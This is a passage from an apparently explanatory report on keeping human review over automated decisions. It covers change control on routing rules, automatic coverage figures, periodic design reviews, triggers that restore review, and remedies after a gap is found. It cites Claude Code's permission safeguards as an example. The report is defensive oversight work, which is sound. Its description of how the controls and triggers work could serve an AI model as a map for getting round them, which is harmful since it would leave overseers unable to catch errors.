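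Change control over routing rules prevents someone from creating an exemption by editing a setting. Before a new rule or model goes live, staff would run it on old cases and report how many more decisions would skip review. If the increase exceeded an agreed limit, the person responsible for the total would have to approve the change. In a small technical example from Claude Code, a project's own settings files can't switch on automatic checks or the mode that bypasses permissions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, so a developer who downloads someone else's project doesn't also get looser permissions. The evidence that routing rules need this control is fairly strong, because the same rule can send 1% or 41% of cases to a person depending on the model's set-up. How large a change should need approval is a matter of judgement.

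Policies go out of date because people copy a figure once and don't update it. Software could calculate actual coverage each month and insert it into the policy, with the date. It should count only reviews by a named person, to avoid the benefits office's mistake of including the second model's checks. The coverage figure can't show whether reviewers exercised judgement, so the policy should also give the latest catch rate from seeded errors. The evidence for this control comes from the many registers and policies that people failed to update by hand, not from a test of the automatic version.

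Periodic review against the original design is meant to catch changes that the other controls missed. Erpenbach calls this "functional continuity review" and wants boards to record at each review whether the system still has the role they approved. This is professional advice without data behind it, but NASA's inspections show why it could help. The Columbia board found that the document defining those inspections was well written but that nobody routinely reviewed it. By 2003, it omitted numerous critical items and still required unnecessary inspections. A review could therefore end some human checks as well as restore others.

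The last control automatically restores review under set conditions. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its checks block three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it stops the agent instead. Anthropic hasn't reported how much harm this prevents.

An office could use a similar trigger. Suppose it samples 200 renewals a month, of which 0.4% are normally wrong, and restores review if it finds four or more errors. It would have a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the error rate rose to 3%, the office would have about an 85% chance of restoring review after the first sample. A new model or a sudden rise in successful appeals could also trigger review without waiting for the next sample.

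A trigger is useless if nobody is left who can review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, proposes that staff regularly practise without the AI, as pilots must without the autopilot, and that reviewers be required to show they can override the system. The drop in Polish doctors' detection rates is some evidence that skills fade, but it doesn't show how much practice would preserve them.

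### After someone finds a gap

An organisation that finds a gap between its policy and its practice can restore human review, replace it with another safeguard, or correct the document. It can also make a different choice for each exempt category.

Restoring review is the right choice when the law requires a person, when errors do serious or permanent harm, or when nobody knows the error rate. It works only if reviewers have time for the extra cases. The benefits office could bring back only the 1,000 backlog cases, which would give reviewers 3,200 cases containing 118 errors. To get within the limit of 75, they would have to catch at least 86 of those errors, or 73%. That would be demanding because they now catch 30%, but it is close to the 70% the committee originally assumed.

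Replacing review is defensible if the new safeguard has passed a test on realistic errors and the exemption meets the five conditions. The test should compare the safeguard with both the review the organisation promised and the review people currently give. An automatic check that catches 40% of errors would improve on the benefits office's hurried reviewers but fall far short of the original design. If managers accept the lower figure, they should say so openly.

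Correcting the document alone is reasonable when the exemption is sound, the total is within the limit, and the people who approved the original design accept the change. If the risk committee properly approved the renewals exemption and only the policy was out of date, there may be nothing else to fix. If the organisation is still deciding on another remedy, it should correct the false statement immediately, because people are relying on it.

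However, changing the documents is also the easiest way to remove a gap between them and practice. American agencies had until April 2026 to adopt safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done and found that some had met the requirements, while others had reclassified systems or still had work to do. A new classification may be correct, but it doesn't make a system safer. Similarly, if the benefits office rewrites its policy to say that people review 22% of decisions, 135 wrong decisions will still take effect each month.

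Correcting the policy also doesn't help people who relied on the old one. The benefits office refuses 700 people a month without human review, and it told them in its policy that a person had examined their claims. The office should write to them, explain that nobody did, and offer them a human review.
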